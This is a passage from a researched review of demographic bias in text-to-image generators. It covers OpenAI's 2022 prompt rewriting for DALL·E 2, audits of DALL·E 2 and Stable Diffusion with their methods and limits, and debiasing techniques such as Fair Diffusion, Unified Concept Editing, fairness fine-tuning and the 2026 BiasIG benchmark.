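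These critics are right about the mechanism. The model's weights didn't change, so b didn't either, and any prompt that the system failed to rewrite still gave the old result. The added words also concerned only race and gender. In examples from *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), DALL·E gave "a family in Kenya" signs of poverty that "a family in California" lacked, and adding a randomly chosen gender to the prompt would not remove them.

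But the measure's main practical advantage was speed. Heaven, who thought it necessary as well as superficial, pointed out that OpenAI could make the fix quickly because it didn't change the model or the training data. Retraining would have delayed any improvement for the million people about to get access. Fiesler, despite the "band-aid" remark, preferred the new results to pictures of only white men and thought one could argue that the output is what matters. A picture of a CEO affects the people who see it, and most of them will never know or care whether the variety came from the model's weights or the prompt.

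That defence works less well for the person typing the prompt. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, objected to the secrecy in New Scientist. OpenAI had announced that it was doing something to underspecified prompts, but it concealed the wording, and users could not check the added words or refuse them. Contributors to *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*, a thread on the company's own forum, complained about this. One called it immoral to change prompts without consent and wanted OpenAI to build a better dataset instead. Another, who used DALL·E for storyboards, had noticed that the ethnicity of some characters varied. This user thought "no default ethnicity" might be a fairer description of the change than "forced diversity", and hoped that it was the aim, but still thought that consent mattered and that OpenAI could respect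 it without giving up on representation.

Users' consent matters most when the system misjudges what they have left open. OpenAI's vice-president Peter Welinder told Heaven that some users complained of too many female Super Marios after the first version of the fix. Anyone who knows the video-game character knows he is male, but a program looking for words like "man" or "woman" would not find any in his name. This is an early case of overcorrection, which means adding demographic variety where the prompt or the facts rule it out. The forum thread also links to pictures for "Mario as a real Italian man", in which the system had apparently changed the ethnicity the user had stated. Even a contributor who complained about the rewriting thought this was a bad example. Welinder said that such cases are hard to predict and that OpenAI could adjust the system after seeing what people were trying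 to make.

Users in 2022 could not see the added words, so someone who got an unwanted picture of Mario could only guess at the cause and could not delete "female" and try again. Starting in October 2023, ChatGPT users could read the rewritten prompts.

Offert and Phan had a different complaint, that OpenAI treated the model as finished and the user's request as the thing to improve. "It did not fix the model but the user," they wrote. They also noted that the fix coincided with DALL·E 2 becoming a commercial product, and considered it mainly self-serving. The timing is equally consistent with OpenAI wanting to reduce a known harm before exposing ten times as many people to it.

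The hidden words also made DALL·E 2 harder to audit. Anyone who typed "a CEO" after 18 July was testing the model and the rewriting together. If 26.5% of the pictures showed women, the auditor could not tell whether the model produced that share on its own or produced 3% and the system had rewritten half of the prompts.

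## 2022 to 2023: outside audits of released generators

Between November 2022 and the end of 2023, outside researchers published the first large audits of DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They examined who appears when a prompt names no group, how the pictures portray those people, and whether users can get something different by asking for it. In the best-known finding, DALL·E 2 supposedly drew white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO". That figure is roughly a head count, so it addresses only who appears. It is often cited alongside OpenAI's prompt rewriting, but it probably describes DALL·E 2 without that rewriting.

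### Counting people in Stable Diffusion

Federico Bianchi, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues published *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* in November 2022. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by an occupation, and made 100 pictures for each of ten occupations. To label the faces, they used CLIP to turn photographs of real people who had stated their own gender and race into vectors. They averaged the vectors for each group, such as all the women, and gave each generated face the label of the group whose average vector was most similar to its own.

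By this measure, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in the US workforce. All of the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were female. With only 100 pictures, a model that shows women about 97% of the time could still produce a result of 100%, but even 97% is well above women's share of US nurses.

In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, but Stable Diffusion showed mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs. This reversal is harder to explain as simple exaggeration. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues argue that the model links whiteness with prestige.

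Bloomberg ran a similar audit in 2023 on more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion pictures, according to an excerpt on beSpacific. Its reporters labelled the perceived gender of the person in each picture by hand. They counted almost three men for every woman, according to another excerpt in the AI Incident Database. Men dominated most occupations apart from low-paying ones such as housekeeper and cashier, and lighter-skinned men were the majority in every high-paying job.

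### Comparing systems without labelling anyone

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tried to measure diversity without assigning a race or gender to anyone in the images. The team, mostly from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, compared DALL·E 2 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.

The team first asked each system for people of stated identities, using prompts such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work". They combined 17 ethnicity phrases with four gender phrases and generated ten pictures for each of the 68 combinations on each of three systems, for a total of 2,040. A model built to answer questions about images turned each picture into a vector, and an algorithm grouped similar vectors into clusters. The team did not define the clusters in advance, but could describe each one afterwards by looking at which prompts had produced its pictures.

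Next they asked each system for pictures of people in 150 occupations, once with the job alone and once with each of 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious" or "compassionate". Ten pictures per prompt made 31,500 per system. The program assigned each picture to the nearest cluster. If a system showed a wide range of people in these jobs, its pictures would spread over many clusters.

The table gives the team's results for 12 clusters as normalised entropy, which is each score divided by log₂ 12. The last column shows the share of job pictures in the largest cluster, whose pictures came mostly from prompts for white people and for men.

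| System | Entropy, identity stated | Entropy, job prompts | Job pictures in largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 47.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 58.2% |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 74.0% |

The scores in the first column are high partly because the team formed the clusters from those same pictures and merged the smallest ones. Comparing the systems is more informative. All three covered a similar range of people when the prompt stated an identity, but DALL·E 2 covered much less of that range when the prompt didn't. For example, 3.9% of the job pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell in a cluster associated mainly with Black people, and more with women than with men, compared with 0.1% of those from DALL·E 2.

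In the final version of the paper, Luccioni and colleagues ranked 146 occupations by the share of women in the US workforce and divided them into fifths. They then measured how many pictures fell in clusters associated with the word "woman":

| Occupations | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
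| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 roughly matched women's share of the workforce in the occupations with the fewest and the most women, but showed too few women in the occupations between. DALL·E 2 showed too few women in all three groups. For race, the largest gap was in the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers. Black people make up 22.1% of the workforce in those occupations, but clusters associated with Black people held 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 4.5% of DALL·E 2's.

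### Did the 97% figure test OpenAI's rewriting?

In March 2023, the first version of *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni and colleagues, reported that over 97% of DALL·E 2's pictures for "CEO", and likewise for "director", fell in the largest cluster. At most six of the 210 pictures for each job fell anywhere else. In the US, women held 29.1% of CEO jobs and 39.6% of director jobs.

Others soon described the result more simply. MIT Technology Review reported that DALL·E 2 "generated white men 97% of the time", in a passage reproduced in href.leiden.digital's *See how biased AI image models are*. Offert and Phan wrote of people who "looked white and male". Both descriptions go a little further than the evidence, because some of the CEOs in the cluster may not look white. About 15% of the pictures that defined the cluster came from prompts that named an ethnicity other than white or Caucasian. None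 came from a prompt for a woman, so a CEO in that cluster almost certainly looks male.

The figure is evidence against OpenAI's prompt rewriting only if the team generated the pictures after OpenAI announced the measure on 18 July 2022, and through an interface that applied it. The project began in early 2023, so the date fits, but it is unclear whether the interface applied the rewriting. The team used DALL·E 2's API, which lets other software send prompts to the model. They wrote that they could not control for words added to the prompt, or tell whether they were getting the same model on different days.

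Their own numbers suggest that the rewriting was not running. If the system had rewritten a share t of the prompts and made half of the added gender words female, roughly t/2 of the pictures would show women even if the model alone never drew any. In the fifth of occupations with the fewest women, the clusters for women held 1.4% of DALL·E 2's pictures, so t was at most about 3%. The clusters may have missed some women, but probably not many, because the average share of women across all five groups of occupations was 17.6% by the clusters and 20% by a separate program that captioned the pictures.

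Either OpenAI did not apply the rewriting to API requests, or the system almost never recognised prompts that began "Photo portrait of a". OpenAI was still rewriting at least some prompts in October 2023. Offert and Phan reproduce a DALL·E 2 picture from that month of a lawyer whose sign carries a garbled version of "East Asia", which the user had not typed.

The 97% figure is therefore best read as an estimate of the model's own skew. In *See how biased AI image models are for yourself* (MIT Technology Review), Heikkilä (2023) took Hugging Face's tools for browsing these pictures as proof of how limited the companies' fixes were. For DALL·E 2, the pictures are weak evidence of how well the rewriting worked where it ran. They may still show a gap in its coverage, because a business that built a product on an API without the rewriting would have passed the original skew on to its customers.

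Two other audits tested DALL·E 2. Naik and Nushi, of Microsoft, published theirs in April 2023, but that date doesn't establish when they made the pictures or which interface they used. For the prompt "person", 70% of DALL·E 2's pictures showed men and at least 70% showed white people, both far above the shares in the world's population. There were almost no women among the CEOs and computer programmers. DALL·E 2 drew no Black workers in 72% of the 43 occupations they tested, compared with 37% for Stable Diffusion. These results also look like those of a model with little or no prompt rewriting.

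Bianchi and colleagues, by contrast, got people with a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features when they entered occupations into DALL·E. They credited OpenAI's "guardrails", although they cited its work on training data rather than the rewriting. The reweighted data are a less likely cause, because OpenAI's samples from April 2022 still showed only male builders. The paper describes DALL·E as already widely accessible, so they probably made the pictures after July.

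| Audit of DALL·E 2 | Made after 18 July 2022? | Rewriting active? | Result for occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Probably | Probably | Varied, but no percentages |
| Luccioni and colleagues | Yes | Probably not | Over 97% of CEOs in the largest cluster |
| Naik and Nushi | Unclear | Probably not | Almost no female CEOs |

The audit most likely to have tested the rewriting thus gives no percentages, and the audits with percentages probably measured the model without it.

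### How the pictures portray people

*Smiling Women Pitching Down* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) audited how often women appear in generated images and how they pose. The title refers to smiles and lowered heads. Smith and colleagues list the study among audits that go beyond counting people to examine details such as facial expression and agency.

*The Digital Mirror* (2025) later measured smiling in 602 workplace pictures from two newer generators, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Ideogram. Only 192 of the pictures showed women, and 72.9% of those women were smiling, about two and a half times the rate for men (29.5%). Showing equal numbers of women and men would not by itself change that gap.

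Generators also depict men and women with different postures and props. *Strike a POSE* (2026) compared images of men and women in the same occupations across four generators. Women were more often idle, posing or framed as if for a portrait, and less often doing the job or looking down at their work. Men more often held the tools of the job, such as a hose, mop or gavel. In 18 of 20 occupations, one of the generators, PixArt-Σ, showed men doing the work more often than women.

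An auditor has to interpret these details in context. A lowered head may look deferential in a portrait but busy over a workbench, so counting lowered heads without checking what the person is doing would mix the two.

Counting how often each group appears in generated pictures does not reveal every stereotype. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for an American man with his car, the car looked new and shiny, but the cars of Ethiopian and Iraqi men looked broken, even though each picture showed one man of the requested nationality. The team also asked for pictures of household objects without people. When the prompt named no place, 99% of the front doors and 96% of the kitchens looked more like those generated for North America than those for Asia or Africa.

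OpenAI's rewriting could put more women among the firefighters, but the model still decided who smiled and who held the hose.

### Asking for something else

A default matters less if users can easily change it. In *Stable Bias*, all three systems produced a wide range of people when prompts stated their identities. Naik and Nushi also concluded that adding a gender, race or age to the prompt usually works, with a handful of exceptions, though Stable Diffusion ignored such words more often than DALL·E 2 did.

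Bianchi and colleagues looked for prompts that failed to override Stable Diffusion's stereotypes. The model produced faces with dark skin for "a poor person", so they tried "a white poor person". Most of the faces still had dark skin, and some now had blue eyes. When they asked for an African man with his "fancy house" or his "mansion", the model produced a simple hut or a broken building. Asking for a "wealthy" African man put him in a suit, but the house was the same sort. A Google image search for an African man and his mansion returned an opulently dressed man outside an ornate house, so such pictures did exist on the web.

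Adding "from diverse cultures" to the prompt increased variety in images of software developers and flight attendants, but not in images of "a terrorist", where the faces kept features the team associates with Middle Eastern men. The team suspects the model treats "diverse" as different from a white American default.

DALL·E had similar failures, although its images of occupations were varied. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it drew a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else. When the team replaced "disabled" with "blonde", the woman led the meeting.

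These findings are compatible because *Stable Bias* combined identities with the neutral phrase "at work", while Bianchi and colleagues chose combinations that contradict a strong stereotype. Bianchi and colleagues give no failure rates for most of their examples, so the examples show that a request can fail but not how often. They defend this approach by arguing that researchers still knew little about these models and that striking examples alert people to a risk more effectively than rates do. They also wanted to counterbalance the attractive pictures that companies and users choose to display.

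Prompt rewriting has the same limit, because it makes such requests on the user's behalf.

### How much of the skew does the model add?

Most of these audits compare the demographics of generated people with those of real workers. Bianchi and colleagues use the term "stereotype amplification" for a skew larger than the one in society, whereas "bias amplification" means a skew larger than the one in the training data. Seshadri and colleagues traced much of the apparent bias amplification to the mismatch between training captions and prompts.

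They had Stable Diffusion 1.4 make 500 pictures for each occupation and prompt wording, 124,000 in all, and drew 500 training images per occupation for comparison. Besides leaving out captions with gender words, they tested the effect of matching the wording alone:

| Training captions used | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 |
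| Only those closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording and without gender words | 4.35 |

Matching the wording of captions to the prompt helps partly because a job title can have several meanings. A random caption containing "president" may refer to the head of a company or a basketball team, but Stable Diffusion produces pictures of national leaders for the word, often American ones. Captions worded like the prompt also mostly accompany pictures of national leaders.

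As a final check, the team used the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of that drop is trivial, because some captions already specify the person's gender. The fairer figure is for captions without gender words, where average amplification was 2.05 points, 84% below the original 12.57.

The team acknowledge that this is a lower bound, since hardly anyone types prompts that match training captions. With ordinary prompts, the amplification left after both corrections depends on the wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", too little to distinguish from zero, but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". The team could not say how much of the remainder comes from CLIP's text encoder, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. Roos and colleagues later considered the baseline in LAION so hard to estimate that, for Stable Diffusion,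 they measured only how the skew changed between settings.

This doesn't undermine the comparison with society, but the source of the skew affects the choice of remedy. If a model mostly copies its training data, the remedy is better data, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

### Weaknesses of the audits, and the auditors' replies

Most of the audits rely on software to label faces, and the software makes mistakes. If errors are equally common in both directions, they make a skew look smaller than it is. Suppose that 3% of the CEOs are women and the classifier mislabels 5% of people of each gender. It will report:

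0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 7.7% women

A classifier that relies on stereotypes could err the other way, for instance by labeling a person in a hard hat as male. Seshadri and colleagues reply that CLIP's gender labels agree with human ones and are more than 95% accurate across racial groups on a standard set of faces. They accept, though, that CLIP inherits biases from its training.

Luccioni and colleagues used two programs to describe each picture in words so that they could compare the results. One program's descriptions mentioned gender for 97.7% of the pictures and the other's for 45.6%, but both gave a share of women of about 30% across the three systems. The team did not treat either description as the truth. The captions never used the word "non-binary", although some of the pictures made in an earlier step came from prompts that included it.

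Racial categories are a weaker point. Bianchi and colleagues used only White, Black and Asian, so a Latino face had to count as one of these. They say that the US census categories are social constructions, chosen for their influence on American life and not because they are objectively true. Naik and Nushi used seven categories. *Stable Bias* used clusters instead of a fixed list, but acknowledges that the phrases used to produce them came mainly from the US census. Auditors cannot avoid the problem by counting only gender, because a model may do well on one attribute and badly on another. *BiasIG* (2026) found that most of the eight openly available models it tested were fairly balanced by sex but not by race.

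Audit prompts also differ from what people normally type. Few users ask for "a photo of the face of a CEO", and small changes in wording can reverse a result. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. They recommend using several wordings. Luccioni and colleagues chose their prompts to imitate one real use, making stock photographs of people at work.

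The focus on occupations drew criticism as well. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) responded in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* with 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and places, making 200 pictures per prompt with each of five models. Removing pictures with nobody in them or with people of different genders left about 2.29 million, 71% of the total. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and human contact, and men in technical or physical work. Women were also under-represented in activities involving money. The stereotypes therefore extend beyond job titles, but the filter removed every picture of a man and a woman together, so the results don't show how the models divide tasks between them in the same scene.

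Auditors also rarely say how much skew would be acceptable. Smith and colleagues found that most studies measure the distance to an ideal, such as equal shares, without setting a limit beyond which a model fails. Many do not justify the ideal either. A developer can learn from such an audit that its model is skewed, but not how much it needs to reduce the skew.

Results for one generator may not hold for another. The four generators in *Strike a POSE* all tended to show men working and women posing, but the occupations with the largest gaps differed between generators. When the team ranked occupations by size of gap, the correlations between pairs of generators ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Results also go out of date. By 2025, DALL·E drew more women than men in most of the cases Hammad and Sowah tested in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four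 text-to-image models*.

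## 2023 to 2026: research methods that change the model's behaviour directly

Prompt rewriting did not correct the skew in DALL·E 2 itself, and only OpenAI could alter that model. But anyone can download the weights of Stable Diffusion, the learned numbers that determine what images it produces. From February 2023, researchers published methods for correcting such open-weight models without training new ones. Fair Diffusion steers each picture while it is being generated, Unified Concept Editing calculates new values for some of the weights, and fairness fine-tuning trains the model further to depict a chosen mix of people. Other researchers have since re-tested all three, and some of their results were much weaker than the original ones.

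### Fair Diffusion

Classifier-free guidance already pushes each picture towards the prompt. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, added a second push, towards a group that the program picks at random. At every denoising step the program calculates:

ε_fair = ε(∅) + w · [ε(c) − ε(∅)] + γ

Everything before γ is ordinary guidance, with prompt c and guidance scale w. The new term γ needs two short descriptions, one of the group the picture should show (e₊) and one of the group it should avoid (e₋). Leaving out the steps that confine the change to the relevant parts of the picture, it is roughly:

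γ = s · [ε(e₊) − ε(∅)] − s · [ε(e₋) − ε(∅)] = s · [ε(e₊) − ε(e₋)]

The number s sets the strength of the push. For gender, the program chooses at random before each picture, with equal probability, whether to push towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse. It does this regardless of what the model would have drawn, so about half of the pictures should show women. Changing the probabilities gives another target distribution, such as 70% and 30%, or the real proportions in an occupation.

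The random draw resembles OpenAI's prompt rewriting but leaves the user's prompt unchanged. The program therefore doesn't have to work out where in a sentence the word "female" belongs, and in the published examples the background and composition hardly change. To determine when the program should act, Friedrich and colleagues proposed a lookup table of biased concepts, such as "firefighter", with instructions for each.

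They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with more than 150 occupations, generating 250 pictures of each and labelling gender with an automatic classifier. They counted an occupation as fair if women made up between 46% and 54% of its pictures. To keep opposite skews from cancelling out, they analysed the 64 occupations that lean female separately from the 86 that lean male. The median of each group moved into the fair range, but some individual occupations stayed outside it.

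Some of that spread is due to chance. Even if each picture were equally likely to show a man or a woman, with 250 pictures per occupation almost one occupation in five would fall outside the range. Other misses had specific causes. For example, Stable Diffusion often generated the appliance when prompted for "a dishwasher", so there was no gender to correct. Instructions to show non-binary people gave unreliable results. The large test covered only gender, and for race and age the paper gives sample pictures but no comparable figures.

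### Unified Concept Editing

In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues changed the weights of the cross-attention layers, where the image network takes in the prompt. Each layer multiplies a token's vector by two matrices. One product, the key, helps determine which parts of the picture the token affects. The other, the value, determines what the token contributes there. Changing the matrices therefore changes how a word such as "doctor" affects the picture.

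The difficulty is that the same matrices process every other word too. The method therefore uses two lists, E for the concepts to edit and P for the concepts to preserve. It looks for the new matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ_E ‖W·c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W·c_j − W_old·c_j‖²

The first part measures how far each edited concept is from its desired output v_i*. The second measures how far each preserved concept has moved from its old output. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

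W = (Σ_E v_i*·c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old·c_j·c_jᵀ) · (Σ_E c_i·c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j·c_jᵀ)⁻¹

A computer can evaluate this formula in less than a minute, with no training.

A toy example shows why the second list matters. Suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, (1, 0) for "doctor" and (0.6, 0.8) for "teacher", and the matrix is a single row that turns a vector into one number. A positive number means the pictures lean male, a negative number means they lean female, and 0 means they are balanced. The aim is to bring the number for "doctor" to 0.

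| | Row W | "Doctor" | "Teacher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Smallest change that fixes "doctor" | (0, −0.5) | 0 | −0.4 |
| Edit that also preserves "teacher" | (0, 0.25) | 0 | 0.2 |

Because the two vectors overlap, correcting "doctor" alone makes teachers mostly female. An earlier editing method, TIME, had this problem because it only discouraged large changes to the matrix overall. The formula above prevents it for any concept on the list, but unlisted concepts can still shift.

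To reduce skew, the desired output for a profession combines the profession with each attribute:

v_i* = W_old · (c_i + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + α_p·a_p)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the vectors for words such as "male" and "female", and the α values set how much of each to add. Unlike Fair Diffusion, the edited model makes no separate random draw to choose a gender. The edit moves "doctor" to a point where neither gender dominates, and the random starting noise determines whether each picture shows a man or a woman.

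The program finds the α values by trial, because no formula gives the right ones. It generates test pictures, uses CLIP to label them, adjusts each α according to the remaining gap from the target, and repeats. Once a profession is within five percentage points of its target, the program moves it to the preserve list so that later edits don't undo the correction.

Gandikota and colleagues tested 35 professions with 250 pictures each. They measured the deviation from an even split as a fraction of the target, so 0 is an even split and 1 means every picture shows the same gender. The average fell from 0.67 to 0.22. For a profession with the average deviation, that is a drop from about 83 pictures of the majority gender in every 100 to 61. The deviation fell from 0.99 to 0.10 for sheriffs and from 0.78 to 0.20 for doctors. TIME reduced the average to 0.44.

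For race, the team showed sample pictures instead of figures because they considered automatic labels too error-prone. They also found that correcting one attribute can skew another. Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a black person" were 48% male, but those of "a native american person" were 96% male, so adding more Native Americans to pictures of a profession could also add more men. Adding the word "successful" to "person" raised the male share from 50% to 88%.

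### Fairness fine-tuning

Both methods depend on someone listing the biased concepts in advance. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) wanted a correction that would also work for unlisted occupations. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own output. In each round, the model generates a batch of pictures for one prompt, a classifier estimates the group of each face, and the program assigns some of the faces to a different group. Training then makes those faces more likely to come out as the assigned group.

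The second decision uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Let p_i be the classifier's probabilities for picture i, and let u_1 to u_N be a set of target labels with the desired mix. The program looks for the matching σ of pictures to labels that minimises:

Σ_i ‖p_i − u_σ(i)‖

Suppose that a batch for "a doctor" contains eight pictures of men and two of women, and that the target is five of each. Three pictures of men need the label "woman" instead. Let m be the classifier's probability that a picture shows a man. The picture's distance to the label "man" is √2·(1 − m), and its distance to "woman" is √2·m. Changing its label from "man" to "woman" therefore adds √2·(2m − 1) to the total distance. This increase is smallest for the pictures of men that the classifier is least sure about, which are pictures 6, 7 and 8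 in the table below.

| Picture | Probability of "man" | Label with a fixed 5/5 split | Chance of the label "woman" with random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Man | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.98 | Man | 1% |
| 3 | 0.97 | Man | 5% |
| 4 | 0.95 | Man | 17% |
| 5 | 0.92 | Man | 38% |
| 6 | 0.85 | **Woman** | 62% |
| 7 | 0.70 | **Woman** | 83% |
| 8 | 0.60 | **Woman** | 95% |
| 9 | 0.10 | Woman | 99% |
| 10 | 0.03 | Woman | 99.9% |

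Relabelling these three adds √2 × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2), or about 1.8, to the cost. Relabelling pictures 1, 2 and 3 instead would add about 4.1 and force the model to make much larger changes.

The last column shows what the method does in practice. Ten pictures from a perfectly balanced model would often split six to four or seven to three, so insisting on exactly five of each is too strict. The program therefore draws the ten labels at random from the target distribution, finds the best matching, and averages over all possible draws. Picture 6 gets the label "woman" only if at least five of the ten labels are "woman", which happens 62% of the time. The program gives each picture its likelier label but ignores pictures whose label is too uncertain. With a cut-off of 80%, for example, it would ignore pictures 5 and 6 and push only pictures 7 and 8 towards "woman". In symbols, the fairness part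 of the training error is:

L_align = (1/N) · Σ_i [k_i ≥ C] · CE(h(x_i), y_i)

Here y_i is the assigned label, k_i is its probability and C is the cut-off. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the classifier h's prediction for picture x_i differs from the assigned label.

Training on this error alone could turn every picture into a generic face, so the full error has two more parts:

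L = L_align + λ_img·L_img + λ_face·L_face

L_img penalises differences from the picture that the original model generates from the same starting noise. This penalty's weight is high when that picture already has the right label and lowest on faces that need to change. L_face penalises faces that don't resemble any real face in a reference collection.

Training requires calculating how a small change in the model's weights would alter the finished picture. This is difficult because the picture comes from a long chain of denoising steps, each using the result of the one before. The exact calculation multiplies so many terms that the answer becomes huge and erratic, and in one test, 1,000 training rounds with it achieved nothing. Shen and colleagues made training work by treating the input to each step as fixed and counting every step equally.

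They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. Their bias score is the average difference in share between every pair of groups:

| Version of the model | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Corrected for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Corrected for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Corrected for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Worst possible score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

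The columns have different scales. Two genders and four racial groups make eight combinations, or 28 pairs of combinations. If every picture showed white men, only the seven pairs that include white men would differ, so the worst possible combined score is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25. The original model's 0.21 was therefore close to the maximum. After the joint correction, the combined score was still 24% of its maximum, compared with 16% for gender and 18% for race. Part of what remains is due to chance, because with 160 pictures per occupation even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.06 for gender, 0.04 for race and 0.03 for the combinations.

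Correcting for race alone increased the gender skew from 0.67 to 0.74. Correcting for gender and race together did not target age, but it reduced the share of people the classifier labelled as old from 20.2% to 14.7%. When the team added a 25% target for that group, the average share reached 24.8% with no loss on gender or race.

Training the image network reduced gender bias about as much as training the text encoder, but it could damage skin texture. It also trained the model to exploit errors in the classifier, which labelled some faces as one gender although people saw them as the other. The team therefore recommended training the text encoder or a short prefix to the prompt. Training a prefix of five tokens reduced gender bias to 0.24.

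### Training-free methods in 2026

The 2023 figures are now mostly of historical interest because they describe early versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer generators have larger networks, often use more than one text encoder, and cost more to train. Several papers from 2026 therefore describe methods that do not change the model's weights.

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, add a correction to the vector that represents the whole prompt. To find the direction for "female", they take ten professions, subtract the vector for "a doctor" from that for "a female doctor", and so on, and average the differences:

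v_A = (1/K) · Σ_k [E(T_k with attribute A) − E(T_k)]

E is the text encoder, T_k is the prompt for profession k, and K is 10. They scale each direction to length 1 and store 14 of them: two for gender, four for race and eight for the combinations. When a user enters a prompt, the program picks a direction at random according to the target distribution and adds it with strength α:

e_target = e_base + α · v_A

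They tested this on FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, using 100 pictures of each of four professions that had not been used to calculate the directions. The table shows normalised entropy for gender and race before and after the correction. The last column shows how recognisable the profession still is. Three image-reading models were asked whether the person was, say, a mechanic, and the score is their average probability of "yes".

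| Profession | Gender entropy | Race entropy | Concept coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.60 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.18 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Nurse | 0.00 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.57 |

These are large gains with little loss of coherence, but the test covered only four professions. The result for nurses, an entropy of 0.68 or about 18% men, also shows the weakness of using one strength for every prompt. The main test used a strength of 1.25 throughout. In a separate experiment, Sambandham and Schön found that pictures of carpenters switched from male to female at about 0.75, while pictures of nurses needed about 1.5 to switch to male. Above about 3, the pictures stopped looking like the profession.

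Correcting gender alone gave a better result for nurses, 0.95, but halved the race entropy for firefighters, from 0.17 to 0.08. The method also shifts everyone in a picture the same way, so "a team of doctors" could become people who all look alike. It covers only four racial categories, because Sambandham and Schön left out Hispanic and Middle Eastern people, whom their classifier often labelled as Indian. Since every correction for race pushes the picture towards one of those four categories, people from the omitted groups might appear less often.

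Text Embedding Steering adjusts the correction as the picture develops. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, use the fact that the model predicts the noise in an unfinished picture. Rearranging the formula for adding noise gives an estimate of the finished picture at any step:

ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t

CLIP compares this preview with descriptions such as "a male person" and "a female person". The program then changes the prompt's vector slightly to bring the preview closer to the assigned group, while penalising any drift from the profession or the original vector. It repeats this over a range of steps, starting once the preview is clear enough to judge but before the layout has settled.

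In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with six professions and 100 pictures of each in five repeated runs, the measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.26 and that of racial imbalance from 0.63 to 0.15. When the team kept only the initial adjustment, gender imbalance was still 0.81, so most of its reduction came from the repeated checking. Checking takes time, however, and Smith and colleagues note that calculating corrections during denoising makes each picture considerably slower to produce. *DebFilter*, by Lee and Kim, avoids this delay by calculating one fixed correction in advance and reusing it for every prompt.

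### What BiasIG found

All the results above come from the teams that invented the methods. *BiasIG*, a benchmark published in April 2026, compared three methods under the same conditions. It has 47,040 prompts covering 179 occupations, 11 kinds of social relation and 12 pairs of opposites such as rich and poor. Some prompts specify sex, race and age, while others leave them open. The BiasIG team generated eight pictures per prompt and labelled them with an image-reading model, which agreed with human labels about 98% of the time on a validation set.

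They first tested eight open-weight models without any correction. For prompts that don't specify the person's demographics, the scores ranged from 82.35 for PixArt-Σ to 89.32 for Stable Diffusion XL, where 100 is a perfect match with the target. Three faster versions of Stable Diffusion XL all scored lower than the original. They then applied three corrections to Stable Diffusion 1.5: Fair Diffusion, the fine-tuned model from Shen and colleagues, and PreciseDebias, which has a language model rewrite the prompt.

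| Model | Score for open prompts | Manifestation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, uncorrected | 86.64 | 64.03 |
| With Fair Diffusion | 89.18 | 58.34 |
| With fairness fine-tuning | 92.29 | 55.92 |
| With PreciseDebias | 93.44 | 57.59 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, uncorrected | 89.32 | 62.51 |

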